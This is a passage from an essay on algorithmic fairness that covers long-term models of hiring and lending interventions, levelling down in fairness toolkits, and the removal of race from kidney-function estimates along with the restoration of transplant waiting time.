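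The blind method may also stop working once people understand it. Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, point out that applicants have an incentive to misreport their field of interest. If enough of them do, field no longer predicts sex, and the method can no longer use it to produce parity. Developers also have an incentive to add features that predict sex, even if those features don't predict ability, because doing so can improve the method's results.

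### A temporary rule for hiring

People's responses can also make an intervention more effective. *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) models workers who decide how much to invest in education before looking for a job. The workers belong to two groups with the same distribution of ability, but education costs more for the group with the worse reputation, where fewer people have done well at work. Hu and Chen intend this to represent real differences in access to resources.

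In this model, treating everyone alike can preserve the inequality. Suppose the two groups are equal in size and firms hire 20 percent of all workers. With one educational standard for everyone, firms might hire 25 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second, because education costs more for equally able people in the second group. The second group then has fewer successes, so its next generation faces the same high costs.

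Hu and Chen's intervention requires equal hiring rates only for the temporary jobs in which workers start out. For these jobs, firms hire the most able 20 percent of each group, and later employers choose freely based on each worker's record. As more members of the second group succeed, education becomes cheaper for the next generation. Hu and Chen proved that the groups eventually reach the same level of success and stay there. By then, firms would hire equally without the rule. The base rates have also become equal, which removes the conflict between statistical criteria.

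Equal selection rates can therefore do harm in the lending model, where a lower cut-off admits people who are less likely to succeed and who are hurt if they fail. They can do good in the hiring model, because the people admitted under a lower educational standard are just as able, and their success helps others.

Hu and Chen's conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the groups have equal ability and that a group's reputation is linked to its costs. They also proved that neither group would end up worse off than under a single standard, but only for a market in which firms want more skilled workers than they can find. In an older model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury, affirmative action could either eliminate a false stereotype or appear to confirm it.

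### When only some employers comply

Hu and Chen also assume that every firm obeys the rule. In *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) simulated a market in which some employers do not. In each round, 1,250 new applicants enter the market and 50 employers hire ten people each. A quarter of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group with lower average scores. Employers who don't comply hire the highest scorers. Those who comply follow one of two versions of demographic parity. Under global parity, a quarter of their hires come from the disadvantaged group, matching its share of all applicants. Under local parity, each employer's hires match its own applicant pool, so if 60 percent of its applicants are disadvantaged, 60 percent of its hires are too.

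If people apply at random, each additional employer who complies brings the same improvement. But if people learn where their group has better chances, members of the disadvantaged group apply more to the employers who comply, and the others hire even fewer of them. In that case, under global parity, the market gets only about halfway to equal hiring rates when 80 percent of employers comply.

Under local parity, by contrast, the first 20 percent of employers to comply barely change the overall hiring rates, but the rates are equal by the time 30 percent comply. With no intervention, the disadvantaged group is hired at about three quarters of the other group's rate, which gives it about 100 of the 500 jobs in each round. If ten employers comply and hire only from this group, it still gets 100 jobs. Equal rates require 125 jobs, which thirteen such employers can provide.

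This equality comes with complete segregation, because the employers who don't comply hire nobody from the disadvantaged group. Applicants go where their chances are best, which produces segregation even though no one in the simulation wants it.

An auditor who examined one employer at a time could also be misled. Under global parity, employers that comply and those that don't accept similar shares of the applicants they receive from each group, even though those that comply hire many more disadvantaged people. Dai and colleagues say that their model is not a realistic picture of a labour market, but it does show that an employer's fairness statistics can depend on what its competitors do.

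Partial compliance can also occur inside a single institution, as in the earlier example of a court whose judges followed a tool's recommendations more closely for one group than for the other. Such selective use can make even fair staff unfair. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) proves that when human decisions are already perfectly fair, the only recommendations that cannot reduce fairness in this way are those that copy the human decisions. An algorithm that only copies those decisions is useless, so an institution with fair staff has to accept some risk or control how staff use the advice.

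### Elster's case for judging procedures

The political theorist Jon Elster, who has written about how institutions allocate university places, military service and layoffs, draws a sceptical conclusion from difficulties like these. As Fazelpour and colleagues present his argument, people who agree on the outcome they want still cannot verify that a policy will bring it about. They disagree about causes, and some outcomes appear only after decades, while others, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, never appear. Someone who already favours a policy can also search for a causal model that supports it.

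Elster concludes that we should judge an institution's decision procedure. A procedure is better the more it removes known obstacles to good decisions, such as prejudice and predictable errors of reasoning. After that, we should "let the chips fall where they may." He calls this view impure because a good procedure can still produce a result bad enough to overturn.

Fazelpour and colleagues object that overturning a bad result still requires someone to evaluate outcomes, and that calling a habit of thought a bias already assumes some idea of what a good decision would be. Elster has a fair answer to the first objection, because recognising that a policy has ruined people takes much less knowledge than predicting that it will. Fazelpour and colleagues concede something close to this.

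A more serious problem is that a good procedure may not settle the question. A lending committee with no prejudices or conflicts of interest still has to decide whether to approve 20, 50 or 80 percent of the applicants in the earlier table. To choose well, it needs some view of what effects the loans will have.

### Judging the whole trajectory

Fazelpour and colleagues propose judging an intervention by its trajectory, the whole course of changes it sets off in a society. Their approach differs from Elster's view and from the focus on ideal end states that Fazelpour and Lipton had criticised. Fazelpour and colleagues discuss three aspects of a trajectory.

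The course of a fairness intervention over time matters as well as its final result. Two counties might both reach equal detention rates in five years. The first might do so by steadily releasing more people from the group it had jailed more often, and the second by jailing more people from the other group until reforms take effect. Comparing only their final statistics would leave out the additional people the second county jailed. Speed also matters, since a quick improvement that stops short of the ideal may be better than a slow one that gets closer. So does learning, because an institution may reasonably accept some harm now to find out how to do better later, as researchers do in clinical trials.

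Another aspect is robustness, which means that an intervention works under a wide range of conditions. A hammer will break a glass almost wherever it strikes, but a fingernail has to tap exactly the right spot. Fazelpour and colleagues think there are ethical as well as practical reasons to prefer robust interventions, even if a more delicate one could in theory achieve a better result. An employer planning a hiring reform, for example, should expect that some competitors won't join in.

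Planning for other people's bad behaviour can be unjust. Suppose a company's customers are racist, and an algorithm predicts that the best-qualified applicant, who belongs to a minority, will therefore do worse in the job. The company goes along with the racism if it ranks her lower, but if it ignores the customers, she may get poor appraisals that damage her career. Fazelpour and colleagues use the case to show that no fairness metric for a single decision can resolve this dilemma, which they also leave open.

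The last aspect is how people represent the trajectory. Anyone modeling a hiring reform has to decide whether to include applicants' schooling, competitors' responses or segregation between workplaces, and these choices partly reflect values. Fazelpour and colleagues therefore want people with different aims and experiences to help build the models.

One might object that decision theory already covers much of this, since it can count harms along the way and assign a value to information. Fazelpour and colleagues reply that such calculations require probabilities that nobody has for a complex society. That is plausible, but it is unclear whether their own proposal can guide anyone who lacks this knowledge. They quote a warning by Chouldechova and the computer scientist Aaron Roth that the predictions of most models of social dynamics are "brittle" to their assumptions.

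As a test, suppose the committee in the lending example doesn't know how many points a default takes off a borrower's score. The table shows how the group's average score changes under three possible penalties, with repayment adding 75 points in each case.

| Approval rate | Default costs 75 points | Default costs 150 points | Default costs 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +12.0 | +10.5 | +7.5 |
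| 50% | +23.3 | +16.1 | +1.9 |
| 80% | +23.3 | +4.9 | −31.9 |

Comparing the policies for robustness lets the committee reject the 80 percent policy without knowing the penalty, because that policy never does better than the 50 percent policy and might do great damage. Choosing between 20 and 50 percent is harder because 50 percent is better in the first two columns and worse in the third.

But all three columns come from the same model. If rejected applicants turn to payday lenders, or if each successful borrower makes credit cheaper for the neighbours, approving 80 percent might look much better. Elster's suspicion applies here too, because a person who can choose a model to get the result they want can choose a range of models the same way. Including more points of view makes that harder. Yet the more models the committee considers, the less likely any policy is to do well in all of them,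 and Fazelpour and colleagues do not say when to stop adding models.

Fazelpour and colleagues' proposal is more helpful about how to proceed. The committee could begin with the 50 percent policy, record what happens to borrowers and decide in advance which results would make it stop. Some borrowers would be worse off before the committee learned anything, but waiting would also harm people. The proposal includes no general rule for weighing these harms, so the committee would have to defend its choice to the people affected.

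### Measuring effects on real people

None of these models follows real people after a fairness rule takes effect. Lydia Liu, who led the lending study, returned to the gap between predictions and their effects in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a working paper with a large group of researchers (Liu, Raji et al., 2025). They argue that an institution that adopts a predictive model is changing a policy, so researchers should study how that change affects decisions and people's lives.

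An agency that offers a training course to unemployed people can select them by risk or by effect. Let $Y(0)$ be the number of weeks a person would be unemployed without the course, $Y(1)$ the number with it, and $X$ the facts the agency has on file about that person. Selecting by risk means offering the course to people with a high $E[Y(0) \mid X]$, the expected number of weeks unemployed without it. Selecting by effect means offering it to people with a high $E[Y(0) - Y(1) \mid X]$, the expected number of weeks of unemployment the course would prevent. In the lending model, the people most likely to repay also benefit most from a loan, so the bank and a regulator would rank applicants in the same order and disagree only about the cut-off.

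Ranking people by risk can give a very different order from ranking them by how much they would benefit from help. An American programme scored people on unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 and required those with high scores to attend employment services. A 2003 study found that the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a more accurate score would not have directed the services to the people who gained most from them. There may still be a moral reason to put the worst-off first. Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the services.

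Cook County, Illinois, also used risk scores to recommend which defendants to supervise before trial, including by electronic monitoring. The 2025 paper estimates that supervision reduced missed court dates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. Selecting by risk may therefore put some Black and Hispanic defendants under surveillance that does relatively little good. Supervision can also create new violations, such as breaking a curfew. The researchers consider their analysis too limited to justify a particular policy, but they think officials who want to watch high-risk people more closely should defend that on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

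A score can also become unfair because an institution improves. Suppose 20 percent of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, regardless of race. If the court starts sending text reminders, the rate might fall to 12 percent in one racial group and 18 percent in another. A judge who still reads the score as a 20 percent risk now overestimates the risk for both groups, but more for the first. The legal scholars John Logan Koepke and David Robinson call such outdated estimates "zombie predictions."

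Long studies of real people are possible. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed. In another trial, caseworkers largely ignored an algorithm's advice about which employment programme would help each person most.

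Even a randomised trial could mislead researchers about a fairness rule for hiring. The usual analysis assumes that treating one person or firm does not affect the others, which is false in the market that Dai and colleagues simulated. If ten of the 50 employers adopted local parity, a comparison with the other 40 would show a large increase in hires from the disadvantaged group, even though that group had gained almost no jobs overall. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the rule had failed, although hiring rates would have equalised if a few more employers had adopted it.

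## When an intervention is justified

A lending committee that knew exactly how each approval rate would affect borrowers would still have to explain why its choice was fair to them. An intervention's justification consists of the reasons that make it defensible to the people it affects, whether or not anyone acted on those reasons. Equalising a statistic does not by itself justify an intervention, because equal rates can make up for a wrong in one setting and, as in the lending model, damage people's credit in another.

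### Where a difference comes from

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement about fair algorithms to unstated beliefs about data. It distinguishes three "spaces." The construct space contains the traits an institution would like to base its decision on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what the institution can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance. The decision space contains the resulting predictions or decisions. Nobody can observe the construct space, so a college that wants to treat similar applicants similarly has to assume something about how its measurements relate to the applicants' real traits.

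One assumption is "what you see is what you get," meaning that measurements distort real traits very little. If that is true, a college can treat similar people similarly by treating applicants with similar scores similarly. Another is "we're all equal," meaning that the groups have nearly the same real traits, so any large gap in their scores comes from how those traits were measured. Friedler and colleagues prove that if this is true, equalising decisions across the groups keeps the whole process from widening the differences between them.

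If the groups do differ, equal decision rates can be unfair to one of them. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of another are ready for a course, but a biased exam passes 60 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. The college responds by admitting 45 percent of each group. Even if everyone it admits is ready, it turns away 15 ready applicants out of every 100 in the first group and only 5 in the second, so the correction now disadvantages the first group.

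Friedler and colleagues also allow a looser reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may really differ, but a college should ignore the difference because applicants did not choose their neighbourhood schools. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) reply in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the moral reasons differ. Hertweck and colleagues add a fourth space for the potential people are born with, so a gap between groups can arise at any of the three steps from one space to the next.

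| Step | Name of the distortion | Example from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| From potential to real abilities | Life's bias | Some students can't afford to take unpaid internships |
| From real abilities to measurements | Measurement bias | Managers give women lower appraisals for equal work |
| From measurements to predictions | Technical bias | The model is less accurate for a group with few past employees |

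People are not responsible for other people's mistakes in measuring them, so it seems unfair for those mistakes to disadvantage them. Hertweck and colleagues observe that people aren't responsible for the circumstances of their childhood either, which suggests correcting for life's bias too. But not all life's bias is unjust. Some of it reflects people's own choices, and some philosophers think that parents who read bedtime stories do no injustice to other children, even if the stories raise their own children's scores.

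This suggests that an institution should enforce demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the gap between them comes from measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Anyone applying this rule needs to know how the gap arose and judge which causes are unjust.

Statistics about the predictions can't supply either. Hardt and colleagues proved this by constructing two situations with identical statistics. In one, a lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the score reflects only wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. The first lender seems to be profiling people and the second does not, yet any test that uses only group, score and outcome must give the same result for both. Imposing equalized odds would remove the first lender's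 profiling but would make the second lender start considering group membership.

### What a prediction is worth to someone

The rule seems plausible for job interviews, but it fails badly in medicine. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) imagine a model that predicts who will get a deadly disease. The people it flags receive a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Everyone is born with the same risk, but past injustice has left group A in areas with little affordable, nutritious food, so more of its members fall ill.

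Suppose poor nutrition means that 200 of 1,000 people in group A will get the disease, compared with 100 of 1,000 in group B, and a perfect test flags exactly those people. The groups have equal potential and the gap comes from unjust "life's bias", so the rule requires equal numbers of flags.

| Flags in A and B | Sick people in A left untreated | Healthy people in B treated |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 (perfect test) | 0 | 0 |
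| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 and 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 and 200 | 0 | 100 |

Each version of parity leads to 100 mistakes that the perfect test avoids. If 150 people are flagged in each group, 50 sick people in A go without treatment and 50 healthy people in B suffer side effects from treatment they don't need. The intervention harms members of the group that already suffered the injustice.

Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule using a similar example, in which a disorder is more common among babies whose mothers breathed factory pollution. They argue that when a test is perfect, no one has even a weak claim to a different decision, because each person already gets the result that is best for her. Parity would harm at least one person, and no one else would have a claim that outweighs her complaint. This argument does not depend on adding up benefits across people, so readers who refuse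 to trade one person's health for another's should also accept it.

The members of group A still have a serious claim, but to decent food, which the test cannot provide. If better nutrition reduced the number of people in A who fall ill to 100, the flags would also become equal, and this time people would be healthier.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that an account of fairness needs to include the utility space, their term for what a prediction is worth to the person it concerns. Any qualified applicant benefits from an interview, so unequal interview rates mean unequal benefits. A loan helps only someone who can repay it, and a treatment helps only someone who needs it, so providing these at equal rates can still benefit people very unequally. One also has to consider what moral claim each person has to receive the benefit or avoid the burden.

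The same result can also be worth more to one group than to another. An interview means more to someone who is unemployed, and a false alarm does more harm to a patient in poor health. This can justify different cut-offs, because the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. An institution that uses different cut-offs for two groups is therefore assuming that the relative harm of these mistakes differs between them. That may be true, but the institution owes people evidence for it.

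Demographic parity may also be appropriate where no one has suffered an injustice. In another example from Hertweck and colleagues, an algorithm sends rescue drones after a flood. One group lives mainly in the crowded city and the other mainly in the suburbs. Suppose 1,000 people are stranded in each place, and there are 60 drones, each of which can rescue ten people in the city or five in the suburbs. Sending all the drones to the city saves 600 people, none of them in the suburbs. Sending 20 to the city and 40 to the suburbs saves 200 people in each place.

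Hertweck and colleagues think everyone deserves rescue equally, so fairness favours equal chances even if people chose freely where to live. They concede this example is less decisive than the one about the disorder, and would accept a compromise between equality and the number saved. In these figures, equality means saving 200 fewer people, which is hard to defend. Still, the suburban residents have a claim to rescue that doesn't depend on any earlier wrong.

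### When a measure becomes a constraint

Even a well-chosen fairness measure can stop being useful when software has to satisfy it. Weerts and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A gap in error rates may mean that a hospital serves one group badly. If the hospital sets its software to close the gap, the software will tend to do so in the easiest way, which may not improve service.

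The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts the decisions of a finished model, shows how this can happen. Suppose a hospital scores people for their risk of cancer and offers a scan to those it flags. Groups C and D each have 1,000 members, of whom 100 have cancer. The score is more accurate for D, perhaps because the hospital has better records for that group. When the cut-offs flag 90 of the 900 healthy people in each group, the hospital finds 80 cancers in D but 60 in C. An analyst would impose equalized odds as follows.

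1. Try every cut-off in each group and plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate. This produces one curve for each group.
2. Look for a point where the curves meet, since equalized odds requires both rates to match. Here D's curve is higher everywhere except at the two ends, where the hospital flags everyone or no one.
3. Allow random choices between two cut-offs. These make it possible to reach points below a group's curve as well as on it.
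4. Among the points that both groups can reach, choose the one with the lowest cost of errors. It will be on C's curve, because that is the lower one. Suppose it is the point C already occupies, with a false positive rate of 10 percent and a true positive rate of 60 percent.
5. Bring D down to that point with two cut-offs. In D, a strict cut-off flags 36 people with cancer and 18 without, and a lenient one flags 84 and 162. The hospital flags everyone above the strict cut-off and tosses a coin for each of the 192 people between the two.

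On average, the coin adds 24 people with cancer and 72 without, so the hospital flags 60 people with cancer and 90 without in D, as in C. The model now satisfies equalized odds, but the hospital misses 20 more cancers in D than before and finds no more in C.

The coin toss is itself a problem because two patients with identical records can get different answers, and the hospital can give neither of them a reason. Weerts and colleagues add that people with middling scores may not be borderline cases, because a model can be badly calibrated, and that the method doesn't limit how many people are subject to the coin toss. A lottery can be fair when people have equal claims, but the hospital has evidence that some of these 192 people are at much higher risk than others.

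Hardt and colleagues see equalized odds as an incentive to predict better for the worst-served group. This makes sense for a bank, which loses money until its predictions for that group improve. In the hospital, much of the harm from poor predictions falls on the patients in D, so the hospital has a weaker incentive to improve them.

Separate cut-offs work better when a bias affects everyone in a group equally. Suppose managers take five points off every woman's appraisal, and a firm interviews everyone who scores at least 70. A cut-off of 65 for women then holds both sexes to the same real standard. But if half of the women lose ten points and the rest lose none, the lower cut-off gives the unaffected women a five-point advantage and leaves the others with a five-point disadvantage, even though the average bias is the same.

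A disease that is harder to detect in one group creates a different difficulty. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people in each of two groups have it, and the best available test finds all 150 in one group but only 100 in the other, with no false alarms. To treat both groups at the same rate, the hospital must flag 50 more people in the second group, but it cannot tell the 50 sick people the test missed from the 850 healthy ones. If it picks at random, it will treat about 3 sick people and 47 healthy ones, so the second group will still benefit less than the first.

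### Levelling down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call it levelling down when an institution makes a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else, as the hospital did to group D. Similarly, a city could make access to public housing equal by abolishing public housing. Philosophers have long used such cases against strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters.

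Levelling down can also insult the people who asked for equality. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court allowed it. The closure treated Black and white residents equally, since neither group had public pools to use, but it also showed that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones.

To see how fairness software reaches parity, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both reached it by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Parity requires equal rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be, so the software uses whichever rate preserves the most accuracy. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of those. Reports on such models usually give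 only the remaining gap, so readers can't tell whether it closed because one group did better or the other did worse.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum for every group. In the cancer example, the hospital might promise to find at least 70 percent of cancers in each group. Suppose a more lenient cut-off in C finds 70 cancers and flags 180 healthy people. Ten more people with cancer then get a scan, 90 more healthy people have an unnecessary one, and nobody in D loses anything. In a test on a standard data set, Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's rate of positive predictions as much as ordinary parity had, but without lowering men's, so the men's loss under parity had been unnecessary. The model was also more accurate than under parity.

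A minimum rate can itself do harm, as a high minimum for loan approvals would in the lending model. Minimums also don't remove conflict between groups when the number of places is fixed. If a firm can interview only 50 people, raising one group's rate lowers another's, but the interviews one group loses go to the other. Weerts and colleagues think the levelling-down objection is weaker in such cases, particularly if the people who gain have suffered from past injustice.

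Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes right. A college that cannot afford to fund women's sports as well as men's may have to cut the men's budget. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while a dispute over same-sex marriage was before the courts, as a temporary step towards extending marriage to same-sex couples. But fairness software usually levels down because that is the easiest way to satisfy a formula, often without anyone noticing, let alone defending it.

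### Five conditions

None of these papers offers a complete test. Together they support five conditions for an intervention that is meant to remedy an injustice.

1. There is an injustice, and those proposing the change know how it produces the gap. Friedler and colleagues and Hertweck and colleagues support this condition by showing that identical gaps can have different sources, and Hardt and colleagues by proving that statistics about the predictions may not reveal which source is at work.
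2. The people the change is meant to help have a claim to what it gives them. This comes from the medical examples of Hertweck and colleagues and of Weerts and colleagues, in which the victims of an injustice had no use for parity.
3. The method gives the benefit to the people who have the claim. Weerts and colleagues supply the reason, which is that software can satisfy a measure while the benefit goes to the wrong people or to nobody.
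4. The costs to others are tolerable, and no greater than the benefit requires. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue for this directly, and the objection of Weerts and colleagues to deciding serious matters by coin toss also supports it.
5. No better alternative is available. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest collecting better data or paying for more cancer screening, and Weerts and colleagues suggest measuring people more carefully.

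The last condition has to refer only to alternatives open to whoever is deciding. A hospital that can't improve a neighbourhood's food supply still has to choose whom to treat, and counting everything a perfect government could do would rule out almost every correction. "Tolerable" is vague, and Mittelstadt and colleagues leave acceptable levels of harm to local discussion. The conditions do not settle every case, but they identify what people would have to argue about, as a recent change in American kidney care shows.

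### Race in the estimate of kidney function

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, a measure called eGFR, from the level of creatinine, a waste product, and facts such as age and sex. A lower eGFR means worse kidney function. From 1999, widely used equations also adjusted the result for race. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stated reason was greater average muscle mass among Black people, and describes this as a misconception. The first equation raised Black patients' estimates by 21 percent, and later ones by 16 or 8 percent.

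The adjustment delayed transplants. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, patients can start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list once their eGFR falls to about 20. Suppose identical blood tests give a Black woman and a white woman an unadjusted estimate of 20. The white woman can start accumulating time, but a 16 percent adjustment raises the Black woman's estimate to 23.2, so she can't start until her unadjusted estimate falls to 17.2. If she loses 1.5 points a year, that takes about 22 months.

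This looks like measurement bias, but the diagnosis was controversial. When two medical societies set up a task force in 2020 to review the adjustment, the debate became known as a "duel over accuracy." Some thought that removing race would be an unscientific concession to activists. Others thought that sorting patients into Black and not Black, without considering ancestry or social circumstances, was what lacked scientific merit. (The suspicion about activists concerns people's motives, which don't determine whether the equation was accurate.)

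If the defenders were right that Black patients' kidneys filter somewhat more on average at the same creatinine level, an equation without race would underestimate kidney function in that group. But that average is a poor guide to the kidney function of a slightly built Black woman, whose estimate the old equation raised as much as a muscular Black man's. This is Hu's problem of choosing a reference class, and better measurement reduces it. The 8 percent adjustment belonged to an equation that also used cystatin C, a second substance in the blood, so adding that one test had halved the adjustment for race.

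The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on how it is used. An estimate that is too high can set a patient back years on the transplant waiting list, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to prescribe too little of some drugs. The case for removing race from transplant decisions is stronger than the case for removing it everywhere, because a patient whose waiting time begins slightly early suffers no medical harm.

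In 2021 the task force recommended an equation without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules for transplants, required race-neutral estimates from July 2022. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. Each tool should be assessed separately, because one that used race to offer some patients extra screening might help them less without it.

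### Giving back lost waiting time

The new equation did not help Black patients whose waiting time had already started late. They had no way to recover the lost time, according to OPTN's *Modify waiting time for candidates affected by race-inclusive estimated glomerular filtration rate*. A second policy, in force from January 2023, gave hospitals a year to search their records and apply to backdate the waiting time of every eligible Black candidate. A candidate qualified if an old blood test gave an eGFR above 20 with the race adjustment and 20 or below without it.

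This remedy fits the injustice more closely than a quota would. The OPTN tried to give each person back the waiting time they had lost because of the equation, whether that was four months or six years, rather than setting a target for the share of kidneys going to Black patients.

But patients needed records to prove what they had lost. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates at a large transplant centre in Illinois.

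| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Recovered waiting time | 109 |
| Had no qualifying blood test in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients recovered 298 years in total, an average of 2.7 years each. In their discussion, Obayemi and colleagues mistakenly call this figure the median and conclude that patients recovered more than the 1.9 years an earlier model had predicted. The median was 1.7 years, slightly less than the prediction. By July 2024, 27 of the 109 had received a kidney. Obayemi and colleagues say the policy undoubtedly saved lives, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group to show how many of the 27 would have received a kidney without it.

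The 104 candidates without a qualifying test may have different claims. Some probably had tests at a clinic or an emergency room whose records the transplant centre couldn't see. The equation may have delayed them as much as anyone, and Obayemi and colleagues recommend providing staff to help them find old results. Others may have learned of their kidney disease only when they needed emergency dialysis, which happens more often among racial minorities. If no one had tested them earlier, the equation did not cause their delay. They have a claim to better access to doctors, which correcting the waiting list can't provide.

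Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants* summarises a national analysis published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. More than 21,000 Black candidates recovered waiting time, again a median of about 1.7 years, but they were fewer than a third of those eligible. Transplant rates for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, and rates for other candidates did not change significantly.

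Other candidates may still have received fewer kidneys, despite that last result. About 30 percent of the waiting list is Black, according to BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*. If the supply of kidneys stayed the same, an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates would mean a decrease of about 2.3 per 1,000 among everyone else, which a study could easily fail to detect.

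A white candidate who has waited four years might object when someone with restored time moves ahead of her, since she did not invent the equation. But she was ahead partly because the equation had started other patients' waiting time late, and she has no claim to keep that advantage. Her loss is not levelling down either, because another patient gets the kidney. This may be little comfort if she dies waiting, and more donated kidneys would be better for everyone. But the OPTN still needed a rule for the kidneys it had, and keeping the old dates would have left Black patients disadvantaged by the mistake.

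The OPTN could also have made the estimates equal by adding 16 percent to everyone's. Patients of all races would then have started their waiting time equally late, and the queue would have been just as fair to new candidates. But doctors also use eGFR to decide when to refer patients to specialists, so the change would have delayed care for many people without speeding it up for anyone.

Restored waiting time helps only people who still need a kidney. It does not help the families of candidates who died or compensate anyone for extra years on dialysis. Some patients are seeking redress in court. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports on a proposed class action accusing the United Network for Organ Sharing of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the adjustment. The organisation replies that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals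 should calculate the scores.

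## Whether the motive behind an intervention matters

A kidney patient who got back four years of waiting time has the same place in the queue whether the transplant network acted out of remorse or fear of lawsuits. Yet people may still insist that a fair intervention must be "motivated," which can mean two things. It can mean that the intervention must respond to an identified injustice and not be an arbitrary adjustment. This is a demand for justification, which the five conditions above spell out. It can also mean that whoever adopts the intervention must do so because of the injustice. That demand concerns motive, the reason a person or institution actually acts.

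### Three firms and one cut-off

In an earlier example, managers took five points off every woman's appraisal, so a cut-off of 70 for men and 65 for women held both to the same real standard. Imagine three firms with managers like these. Each used to interview everyone who scored at least 70 for promotion, and each now lowers the cut-off for women to 65. (Since 1991, American law has forbidden employers to use different cut-offs by sex on employment tests, so suppose the firms are elsewhere.)

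| Firm | Why the cut-off changed | Did the firm act fairly? | Is the result fair? | What happens when the extra interviews become costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing | It found the five-point penalty and wanted to make up for it | Yes | Yes | It keeps the change while the penalty lasts |
| Publicity-minded | It feared a news story about how few women it promotes | Only outwardly | Yes | It keeps the change while bad press would cost more |
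| Careless | A programmer typed the wrong number | No, it made a mistake | Yes, by luck | It goes back to 70 once someone notices |

A woman whose work deserves 72 points gets 67, and all three firms now interview her. Suppose a man with 68 points asks why a woman with 66 got an interview and he did not. The repairing firm can tell him that her work deserved 71. The same answer is true at the other two firms, but nobody there knows it. If someone checked the appraisals, those firms could give that answer and so meet the demand for justification, but the evidence would not give them the right motive.

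The repairing firm looks better partly because of its investigation rather than its motive. If the penalty had been eight points, it would have set a cut-off of 62, while the publicity-minded firm would have stopped wherever its figures looked respectable. A well-meaning manager who mistakenly believed that the penalty was ten points would set the cut-off at 60, and the firm would then interview a woman whose work deserved 65 but not a man whose work deserved 69.

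Motive matters more for what happens later. The repairing firm has a reason to pay for the extra interviews while managers penalise women, and to restore the old cut-off when they stop. A firm that cares about appearances might drop the change too early, or keep it after it has become unfair to men. The incentive to look fair can also change quickly. Law360's *Accenture Pays $25M To End DOJ's Suit Over DEI Practices* reports that the consulting company settled allegations of discriminating by race or sex in hiring and employment, part of the Trump administration's efforts against diversity programmes. An American employer that adopted such a programme for its reputation now has a similar reason to abandon it. Committed employers face the same legal risk, so a good motive makes a change more likely to last but does not guarantee it.

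### Fairness as equal concern

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, the philosophers Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, rather than on the outcomes for those groups. They draw on P. F. Strawson, who held that we resent people for failing to show us goodwill. If someone steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but you have reason to resent only the contempt. They also draw on the economist Gary Becker, who treated an employer's prejudice as a preference that the employer will pay to satisfy.

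Concern is hard to observe directly, but it affects how a decision-maker weighs mistakes, and so which cut-off makes sense. An employer who thinks that turning away a good applicant is $k$ times as bad as wasting an interview on an unsuitable one should interview anyone whose probability $p$ of being good satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

An employer who sets $k$ at 3 for men and 1 for women will interview men who have at least a 25 percent chance of being good, but will interview women only if their chance is above 50 percent. Babic and Johnson King argue that this difference reveals unequal concern. Thresholds also affect the ratio of false positives to false negatives, so that ratio is evidence of concern too.

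An algorithm's mistakes can be misleading evidence even when the groups have the same base rate, as in Hedden's example of coins in two rooms. The algorithm used the same threshold for everyone, but in room A it wrongly predicted heads three times as often as it wrongly predicted tails, while in room B it made both mistakes equally often. An investigator would have to look at the thresholds and scores as well as the mistakes.

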